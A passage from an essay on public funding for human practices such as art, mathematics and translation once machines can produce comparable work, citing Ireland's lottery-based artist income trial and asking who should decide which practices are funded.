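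The case for public funding assumes that practices need paid posts and teachers, and it depends on an answer to Rawls. In 2022 Ireland began a trial that paid 2,000 artists €325 a week. It chose them largely by lottery from eligible applicants, so officials didn't have to decide whose art was best. That fits Dworkin's idea of keeping a range of options open. A similar scheme could pay people to spend several years on a hard problem or a novel, whether or not a machine had already produced a comparable result. Taxpayers who may care about neither would fund it, and the money couldn't supply readers.

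Someone also has to decide which practices get funding. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour want people with a stake in a practice's less visible functions to have a real part in such decisions. Fields medallists can get a letter published in a newspaper, but apprentice translators, junior lawyers and fifteen-year-olds mostly can't, even though they have more years of practice to lose.
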